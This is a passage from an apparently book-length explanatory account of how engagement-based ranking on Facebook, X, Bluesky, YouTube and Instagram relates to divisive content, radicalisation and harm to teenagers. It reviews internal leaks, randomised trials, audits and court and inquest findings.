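That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so it had its own reasons to complain. But a Facebook researcher who looked into the problem that November found that BuzzFeed links with more negative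 comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a shocking story might attract both, but the pattern still gave publishers a reason to prefer shocking stories.

Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the party's posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

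These are the parties' own explanations, and parties have a reason to blame an algorithm rather than admit that they chose to run a nasty campaign. Independent figures are inconclusive. A security company found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its weights. Still, the parties' accounts are specific, come from several countries and are consistent with what the formula rewarded.

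### Fixes that Facebook adopted and refused

Facebook's team for reducing harmful content could demote a suspect post by cutting its score, for example by half. This was one of the team's main tools, but it often failed. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation, scores had no effective upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion points. Half that score was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Demotion could also fail with ordinary scores. In the example above, halving the insulting post's 1.64 points gives 0.82, which is still higher than the holiday photo's score.

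Staff also identified a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. For example, if a user had a 2% chance of resharing a post and each reshare was predicted to add 50 points further along the chain, the post gained one point. Company researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, so this boost favoured posts that were more likely to contain them.

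In early tests, reducing the boost for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led work on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not adopt it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

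Facebook reduced harmful content in at least one case without lowering engagement, by giving less weight to the angry reaction. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook cut the reaction's weight from 5 to 1.5 and then, in a change planned for around October 2020, to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

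Facebook also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement. The change also didn't remove the incentive to provoke. In the example above, the insulting post would still lead by 1.34 points to 0.51 if emoji reactions had no weight, because most of its points come from comments.

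Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before social media. That is true, but Facebook's researchers had claimed only that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering them when he told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

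### Myanmar

The most serious accusations against Facebook concern Myanmar, where, starting in August 2017, the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. United Nations investigators collected hundreds of accounts of killings, gang rape and the burning of villages. In March 2018 their chairman, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role" (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018).

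The investigators' report that August was more restrained, calling the role of social media "significant" and describing Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. Euronews (2018) quotes its finding that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective", although it had improved in recent months. According to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), the report also traced the violence to decades of discrimination and to hate speech by the military and others, which the civilian government had failed to address.

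These findings mainly concern what people could post and how slowly Facebook responded. The investigators' detailed findings, which Sri Lanka Brief reposted as *OHCHR Myanmar report*, recommend that platforms base content moderation on human rights law. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using it to incite violence, and it hired more moderators for Myanmar. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had also actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya because hateful posts attracted engagement.

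Facebook introduced the 2018 weights after the violence of August 2017, so they cannot have contributed to it. Amnesty's argument therefore depends on the earlier ranking system, which also used likes, comments and shares. Facebook staff later treated ranking as a danger in countries like Myanmar. By April 2020 the company was reducing the downstream boost there and in Ethiopia. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that Facebook also tested a ranking change to limit inflammatory posts in high-risk countries such as Sri Lanka.

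It is hard to divide the blame between ranking and moderation because failures in each increase the harm from the other. If a ranked feed shows a hateful post to 1,000 people an hour and moderators take 48 hours to remove it, the post reaches 48,000 people. An unranked feed that showed it to 500 people an hour would halve that number, and so would moderators who removed it in 24 hours. To estimate how much ranking added in Myanmar, researchers would need to know how far the posts would have spread without it, and only Facebook has the data for that. The evidence that Facebook moderated badly is much firmer than the evidence about its ranking.

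### Turning Facebook's algorithm off

Academics and Meta together ran the largest set of randomised experiments on Facebook's feed around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta could not block publication. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the project, said the company had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Wagner still considered the studies rigorous.

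In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users three months of a chronological feed (newest posts first). These users spent much less time on the platforms. A Facebook employee had said in a 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", that use drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off.

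On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced users' exposure to uvicil posts by almost half, but it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. It had no detectable effect on users' political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party's supporters).

Two related trials also found no change in attitudes. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced the amount of political news they saw. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups for some of 23,377 users. Such posts made up 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of eight measures of political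 attitudes. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

Researchers later disputed what the chronological feed trial had compared. During the trial, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary algorithm, many of them to limit false claims of election fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to show that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

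The trial found that the algorithmic feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm's feed would have contained only about 22% less. This estimate is rough because the election fell in the middle of the trial and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently.

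Bagchi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that Facebook's usual algorithm protected people from misinformation as well as the trial suggested. Their criticism has less bearing on the finding about attitudes. Because the trial tested a version that showed less misinformation, it may have missed an effect of the usual algorithm on attitudes, but they do not show that such an effect existed.

### Turning X's algorithm on

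People in the Facebook trial had already been using the ranked feed, so removing it could not show what happens when someone first starts using one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both turning the algorithmic feed on and turning it off, without X's cooperation. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the trial, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed.

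Among people who had used the chronological feed, those the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological one. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of views about policy and current events. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. People who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

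Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on people's opinions. 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed, compared with 1,206 on the chronological one, so a small sample does not explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one, while posts from news organisations made up 27% and 11% respectively. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 12% of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on it. People still see posts from accounts they follow after turning the algorithm off.

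This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who deliberately chose the chronological feed may respond differently from people who accepted the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other known differences, but they could not adjust for personality. The shift also seemed to occur among Republicans and independents but hardly at all among Democrats.

The result does not show that X intended to favour conservatives. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), says that the algorithm promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. The posts the algorithm chose had several times as many likes and comments as those in the chronological feed.

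### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues tested whether users want the posts that engagement ranking favours. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set contained the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and the other contained the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

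The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. The algorithm therefore seems to have chosen political posts that people would react to but did not want.

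In a simulation, ranking by what users said they wanted reduced anger, partisanship and political hostility. But the posts became less partisan mainly because fewer came from the other political side, and less hostile mainly because fewer attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This approach might therefore make feeds more pleasant and more one-sided. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with millions of posts might get a better result.

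A trial on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, had a similar result for anger. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. Its users came to think people in their network were more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

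### Reducing hostility by changing the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 X users and measured how the users felt about the other party (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed attitudes such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down in some users' feeds and adding more of them to others'.

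Users who saw fewer such posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. The two changes had opposite effects of similar size, which is reassuring. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

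The study shows that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but it did not test whether X's algorithm promotes such posts more than a neutral feed would. The hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, but political posts as a whole got more engagement than other posts. Ranking by engagement could therefore still increase the number of hostile posts people see.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted constructive posts or posts likely to interest both parties, and another added reliable news. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their ordinary feeds.

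Taken together, the new algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The result was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the researchers examined ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

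People using the new algorithms spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The drawbacks and the benefit were both small, but the extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The effect might be larger if a platform changed every feed.

### Why the results differ

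The table compares the trials that measured political attitudes.

| Study | Change to the feed | Length of change | Feelings about the other party | Other political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram algorithms off | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
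| Gauthier and colleagues | X algorithm on | 7 weeks | No detectable change | More conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X algorithm off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts on X | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer | Not a main outcome |
| Stray and colleagues | More constructive posts or news on three platforms | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower | No change in support for partisan violence |

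The Facebook and X results differ partly because only the X trial tested turning the algorithm on. Turning it off had no detectable effect on attitudes on either platform. Nobody knows whether turning it on would have changed opinions on Facebook.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median US Facebook user saw in 2020, compared with about half of the posts collected from participants' feeds in the X trial. The algorithmic feed increased political content on X, while the chronological feed increased it on Facebook. Switching between the two feeds could therefore have had different effects on each platform.

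The choice of outcome also affects the results, because opinions about a current prosecution or a foreign leader probably change more easily than feelings about a party someone has disliked for years. Affective polarization changed only in the two studies that chose posts for their tone, their appeal across parties or their value as news. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but may bring in others, so it is a much weaker test of whether hostile posts matter.

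Trial length explains less of the difference in results. The effect in the one-week trial on X was at least as large as in the six-month trial across three platforms. The longer trial is better evidence that an effect can last. The shorter one changed feeds more drastically, removing about 91% of the hostile political posts that users would otherwise have seen.

Some of the disagreement may reflect the size of the effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, but the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was less than a quarter of that, so both studies could be right if feeds have small effects on polarization.

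### Ranking and political division

The evidence that engagement ranking can promote angry and divisive posts is fairly strong. Facebook's own researchers reported it, and independent researchers measured it on Twitter and Bluesky. The evidence that ranking makes people dislike their political opponents more, known as affective polarization, is weaker. Hostile posts can have that effect, but neither trial that switched a platform's own algorithm on or off found a change in it. X's algorithm did change some users' political opinions.

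These trials changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they could not test what the Polish and Spanish parties described. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that the benefits would grow if a whole platform adopted its algorithms, because politicians and journalists would adapt to them. That is plausible, and by the same reasoning, a bad formula could do more harm than the trials found. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen countries or regions and comparing what parties and publishers posted there and elsewhere. Facebook reduced its downstream boost in a few countries before the rest, but it chose them because they were at high risk of violence, so a simple comparison with other countries would be misleading.

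## YouTube recommendations and the question of radicalisation

Critics said that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers, one video at a time, to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists. Researchers have since found that some viewers did move toward such content and that some recommendations pointed to it, but they have found little evidence that the recommendations caused the change in viewing. Most of the direct tests date from after January 2019, when YouTube changed the system its critics had described.

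### From clicks to viewing time

YouTube recommends videos on its homepage, in a sidebar and, with autoplay, as soon as the current video ends. Like other recommenders, it first picks a few hundred candidates and then ranks them, as Covington and Adams explained in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). According to The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the system ranked the candidates by how long the viewer was predicted to watch each one.

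Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. A video with a misleading title gets 100 clicks, but people leave after half a minute, so it produces 50 minutes of viewing. A documentary gets 50 clicks, but people stay for eight minutes, so it produces 400 minutes. Ranking by viewing time instead of clicks would therefore put the documentary above the misleading video.

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos for clicks. It switched to viewing time for suggested videos in March of that year and for search results later in the year. YouTube explained that the old method had rewarded videos that attracted clicks but didn't keep viewers interested. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and said the change would also create more revenue for its partners. Viewing time is only a proxy for satisfaction, since people can spend an hour on videos they later regret watching. By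 2019, YouTube said it also used likes, dislikes and surveys.

### The accusation and YouTube's response

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known accusation that YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers in a 2018 New York Times article. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* recounts that videos of Donald Trump led to recommendations for white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, while videos of Bernie Sanders led to claims that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. According to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), a former YouTube employee said that the software promoted harmful videos because they were engaging, and that the company had rebuffed internal attempts to fix this. In 2019 the New York Times reported on Caleb Cain, who said he had been radicalised through YouTube.

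These accounts are good evidence that YouTube sometimes recommended extreme videos, but they cannot show how often it did so or what people like Cain would have watched without those recommendations.

In January 2019 BuzzFeed reported that YouTube was still recommending conspiracy videos and hate groups after ordinary news searches. Soon afterwards, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and of harmful misinformation, such as fake miracle cures. Fortune (2019) interpreted the announcement as a response to the story. The change affected under 1% of videos and began in the United States. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in searches and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

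That June, Google (2019) said views of this content from recommendations had fallen by more than half in the US. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that people were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube defined the category and did the measuring, so these figures are weaker evidence than an outside audit. In April, Fortune (2019) had reported that the company declined to say whether it had abandoned viewing time as a measure of success.

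### Did viewers move towards the extremes?

The first large study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), used 72 million comments from 349 channels to track whether commenters moved towards the "alt-right", whose channels promoted white supremacist ideas. The supposed gateways were the "alt-lite", which flirted with such ideas but disowned them, and the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ.

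The researchers tracked people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups. Of these, 619,501 were still commenting in 2018, and about 12% of them commented on at least one alt-right video that year, compared with 3.6% of people who had previously commented only on large media channels. Most of the 12% left just one or two such comments.

People also moved from the alt-right to milder communities. Among those who had commented only on alt-right videos in 2017 and were still active in 2018, 45% commented on alt-lite videos that year and 54% on media channels. These communities were much larger, so even aimless browsing would have led many people to them. The higher rate among alt-lite and intellectual dark web commenters is still evidence of a link with the alt-right, but shared interests could explain it as well as recommendations could.

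Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected over two million non-personalised recommendations and simulated viewers following them at random. About one in 25 simulated viewers who started at an alt-lite channel came across an alt-right channel within five steps when following recommended channels, compared with about one in 2,000 when following recommended videos. The researchers said they could not draw bold conclusions from this, partly because personalised recommendations might look completely different.

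Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, studied the browsing records of 309,813 Americans who used YouTube on desktop computers between 2016 and 2019. Such records include people who never comment. Far-right videos did not become more common as a session went on, as they should have if recommendations were pulling people towards the far right. They were also no more common in longer sessions.

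About 36% of views on far-right channels came straight after another YouTube video, compared with 40% on mainstream left-leaning channels. Another 8% came from the homepage, so recommendations could account for roughly 44% of far-right channels' views. Most of the rest came from other websites and searches. People who mainly watched far-right channels were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit other far-right sites. This suggests that many were already interested in far-right content when they came to these channels, but the records did not include the recommendations people saw and ignored.

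Chen and colleagues filled that gap with a browser extension that recorded both recommendations and views. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube, reports that 9.2% of their participants watched a video from an extremist channel. It lists their study among the six out of seven that implicated the recommender. But Haroon and colleagues note that under 1% of the recommendations Chen's participants followed led to extreme channels.

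*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who watched extremist videos tended to subscribe to the channels already. This counts against the idea that YouTube was constantly steering new viewers to extremists, though some subscribers may have first found the channel through a recommendation. A small percentage of YouTube's audience can also be many people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimated that 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos in an average month. Paul, in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, quotes researchers who warned that even low levels of amplification could do damage across such a large audience.

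### What automated accounts found

Haroon and colleagues got more worrying results using 100,000 automated viewers. Each watched 100 political videos of one leaning, for 30 seconds each, to give YouTube an apparent preference on which to base its recommendations. The viewer then recorded its homepage and followed the top recommendation up to 20 times.

The researchers scored each video's slant based on who shared it on Twitter. If the people sharing it followed C well-known conservatives and L well-known liberals, its slant was (C − L)/(C + L), which ranges from −1 (entirely liberal) to +1 (entirely conservative). The median homepage video had a slant of −0.25 for accounts trained on left-wing videos and 0.29 for accounts trained on right-wing videos. After 20 steps, accounts trained on right-wing videos were seeing 1.37 times as many right-wing videos as at the start, and accounts trained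 on left-wing videos were seeing 1.32 times as many left-wing videos.

The preprint concluded that recommendations became increasingly radical, but the published version, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, is more cautious. For accounts trained on the most right-wing videos, the average slant of the right-wing videos they reached rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. This means that conservatives' share of the well-known accounts followed by people who shared the videos rose from 88.5% to 89.5%. Slant is a poor measure of extremism, because a mainstream party broadcast could score as high as a call for violence if conservatives were the only people who shared it. The published study also found that a growing share of recommendations came from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, which is better evidence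 for the critics.

Results from automated accounts and browsing records differ partly because the accounts show what YouTube recommends, while the records show what people watch. An automated account follows every recommendation, whereas a person can ignore an extreme video, search for something else or close the browser. The automated accounts had also watched only political videos, while news made up just 11% of viewing in the browsing records.

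### Separating the viewer from the algorithm

Neither method can show what a person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to estimate this by copying real people:

1. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, in the same order, as a real person had.
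2. One account went on to watch that person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three followed recommendations instead, choosing the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

Across 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news, the three accounts that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real person went on to watch. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. If YouTube was pushing people towards the extremes, the accounts should have ended up with more partisan videos than the real person.

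In a second experiment, accounts with far-right viewing histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate ones, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Someone who loses interest in extremism may therefore keep getting extremist recommendations for some time.

The weak point is the comparison with real viewers. These viewers had used YouTube before the experiment's first video, and YouTube had recommended some of the videos they chose. If YouTube had helped form their taste for far-right videos, the researchers' method would count that taste as the viewers' own preference. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and could not rule out different results at a normal pace.

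### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Most of these studies measured what people watched rather than what they believed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied opinions in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and used real videos about political issues such as gun control and the minimum wage.

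The team's 2023 working paper describes the method for three of the experiments. After an opening video, participants chose from four recommendations and could watch up to five videos in all. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a slanted system, which mostly offered videos on the same side as the last one, or a balanced system, which offered both sides equally. The slanted system changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions.

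Liu, Baum and colleagues deliberately made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, so the result is relevant to earlier and possibly worse versions of the software. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments could not test the effects of months of viewing, or the effects on a few unusually susceptible people. A system that radicalised one viewer in 10,000 would probably radicalise nobody in a trial of this size.

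Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. They then compared the viewing histories of 52 people who had become much more willing with those of 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

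The videos watched by the more extreme group contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language. However, the group's exposure to both fell during the year, whereas gradual radicalisation should have increased it. Chandio and Nithyanand also found that changes in what channels produced tended to come before changes in what people watched. For anger, channels and viewers in the more extreme group influenced each other, so channels may have been responding to their audiences as well as leading them.

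These findings are tentative. The statistical tests drew thousands of videos from the histories of only 52 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The study also did not record what YouTube recommended.

### The years before 2019

The accusation concerned YouTube up to 2018, and nobody outside the company can now test that system. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that researchers would have to recreate the old YouTube to do so. The comments and browsing records go back far enough, but neither shows what YouTube recommended at the time. The recommendations that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected date from May to July 2019, after YouTube had begun changing the system.

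If YouTube's own figures are right, its changes led people to watch 70% less borderline content through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to, so the old system had produced more than three times as much of this viewing. Later audits that found little amplification may therefore show that the changes worked, rather than that the critics were wrong. The browsing records are the best evidence against a strong effect in the earlier years, because three of their four years came before the changes, but they would not reveal a slow effect on people's tastes.

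### Could a recommender change what people want?

Recommendations depend on a viewer's tastes, and what the viewer then watches can change those tastes. As in the urn model of predictive policing, this feedback loop requires no bad intent. It can narrow what someone watches even if the software is designed only to predict their next choice.

A system rewarded for engagement over a long period could also gain by changing the viewer's tastes. Suppose Ana enjoys cookery videos and will watch them for 30 minutes a day. She watches political rants for only 20 minutes a day at first, but after 20 days she is hooked and watches them for 45 minutes a day.

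| What the system recommends | Days 1–20 | Days 21–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 600 minutes | 2,400 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
| Political rants | 400 minutes | 3,600 minutes | 4,000 minutes |

On the first day, a system that maximises that day's viewing recommends cookery to Ana, while one that maximises viewing over 100 days recommends rants. The second system does this without anyone programming it to manipulate her, as long as it has learned from other viewers that people who see rants early on watch more later.

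YouTube's published goals fell between the two. Covington and Adams described a model that predicted how long someone would watch each recommended video. But in 2012 YouTube said it favoured videos that increased viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". That goal rewards long sessions, though not necessarily changes in taste over months.

The argument applies to extremism only if extreme tastes lead people to watch more and recommendations can create those tastes. The browsing records give some support to the first condition. Typical members of the far-right audience watched up to almost twice as much each month as those in the left, centre and right audiences, though keen viewers may be more drawn to far-right channels in the first place. The experiments by Liu, Hu and colleagues give little evidence that recommendations create extreme tastes, at least over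 a single session.

There is no direct public evidence that YouTube's software ever learned to shift people's tastes to keep them watching. In the experiment with copied viewing histories, the software offered the heaviest far-right viewers milder videos than they chose for themselves. A system that had learned to strengthen their taste for extremism would be expected to offer more extreme ones. But the experiment took place in 2023, four years after YouTube began to change its recommendations.

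## Instagram, YouTube and harm to children

Critics said YouTube's recommendations changed what adults believed. Parents, doctors and US state governments have said that YouTube, Instagram and rival apps damage children's mental health. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against the companies, but scientists still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers in general.

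### The features and the harms

The dispute is mostly about five features: ranked feeds and autoplay, both familiar from Facebook and YouTube; suggested accounts to follow; endless scroll, which keeps adding posts so the feed never ends; and notifications, which prompt users to return to the app.

Meta, which owns Instagram, knew that notifications increased use. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes an internal presentation from May 2020 in which arrows lead from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Another presentation, from August 2022, reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at times when most people are asleep. These are Meta's own categories, not medical diagnoses.

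Harm from recommended content is different from harm from heavy use. Suppose Ella spends 20 minutes a day on Instagram, watching almost nothing but extreme dieting videos that the app picks for her. Ben watches harmless football clips until two in the morning and is too tired for school. A daily time limit would help Ben but not Ella. She would benefit from better recommendations, though these might keep Ben up even later.

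Account suggestions can also put children in touch with dangerous adults, even without heavy use or harmful posts. According to the New Mexico judgment, an internal Meta document from June 2019 reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers, adults who befriend children to abuse them.

### Meta's research on teenage girls

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from internal Instagram research that Frances Haugen had leaked. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, teenagers had blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression.

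The findings came from several studies. One combined interviews and diaries from 40 teenagers with a survey of about 2,500 in Britain and the United States. In another, larger survey in several countries, people reported whether they had recently had any of 12 problems, such as loneliness, anxiety or dissatisfaction with their bodies. Those who had a problem then said whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. Among teenage girls with body image problems, 32% said Instagram made those problems worse.

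Meta correctly objected that the "one in three" slide left out that the figure covered only girls who had body image problems. This makes a large difference. If half of all girls had body image problems, for example, 32% of that half would be 16% of all girls. Meta also said that on the other 11 problems, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

The Journal had also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the US traced those thoughts to Instagram. Meta replied that these teenagers were about 1% of everyone surveyed, but 1% of Instagram's teenage users would still be a very large number of children.

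Like other leaked research, the surveys are better evidence of what Meta knew than of Instagram's effects, because people often misjudge what affects their mood. A girl who says Instagram eases her loneliness may be as mistaken as one who says it worsens her body image. What Meta knew also mattered more in court. The states' investigation of Meta followed the newspaper reports (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

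### Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. Her family had seen no sign that she was seriously ill. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, heard evidence from her Instagram and Pinterest accounts.

In her last six months Molly had liked, saved or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them (13%, or about 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had emailed her recommendations for images about depression. A child psychiatrist told the inquest that he had slept badly for weeks after looking at the material.

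Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and well-being policy, said most of the Instagram posts shown to her in court were safe because they let people express their feelings or ask for help. She apologised that Molly had seen some that broke the company's rules. A Pinterest executive accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it.

Walker concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while "suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content", and declined to record a verdict of suicide. He found that algorithms had led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not asked for, and that this material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

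This is strong evidence about one child, because the coroner, Walker, could examine what she had seen. It is a case of harm from recommended content, regardless of how many hours she spent online. Walker could not determine what would have happened without the recommendations, since a depressed teenager may also search for such posts. Coroners in England are also not allowed to decide who is legally liable. He later urged the government and the companies to consider separate platforms for adults and children.

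### Teenagers in general

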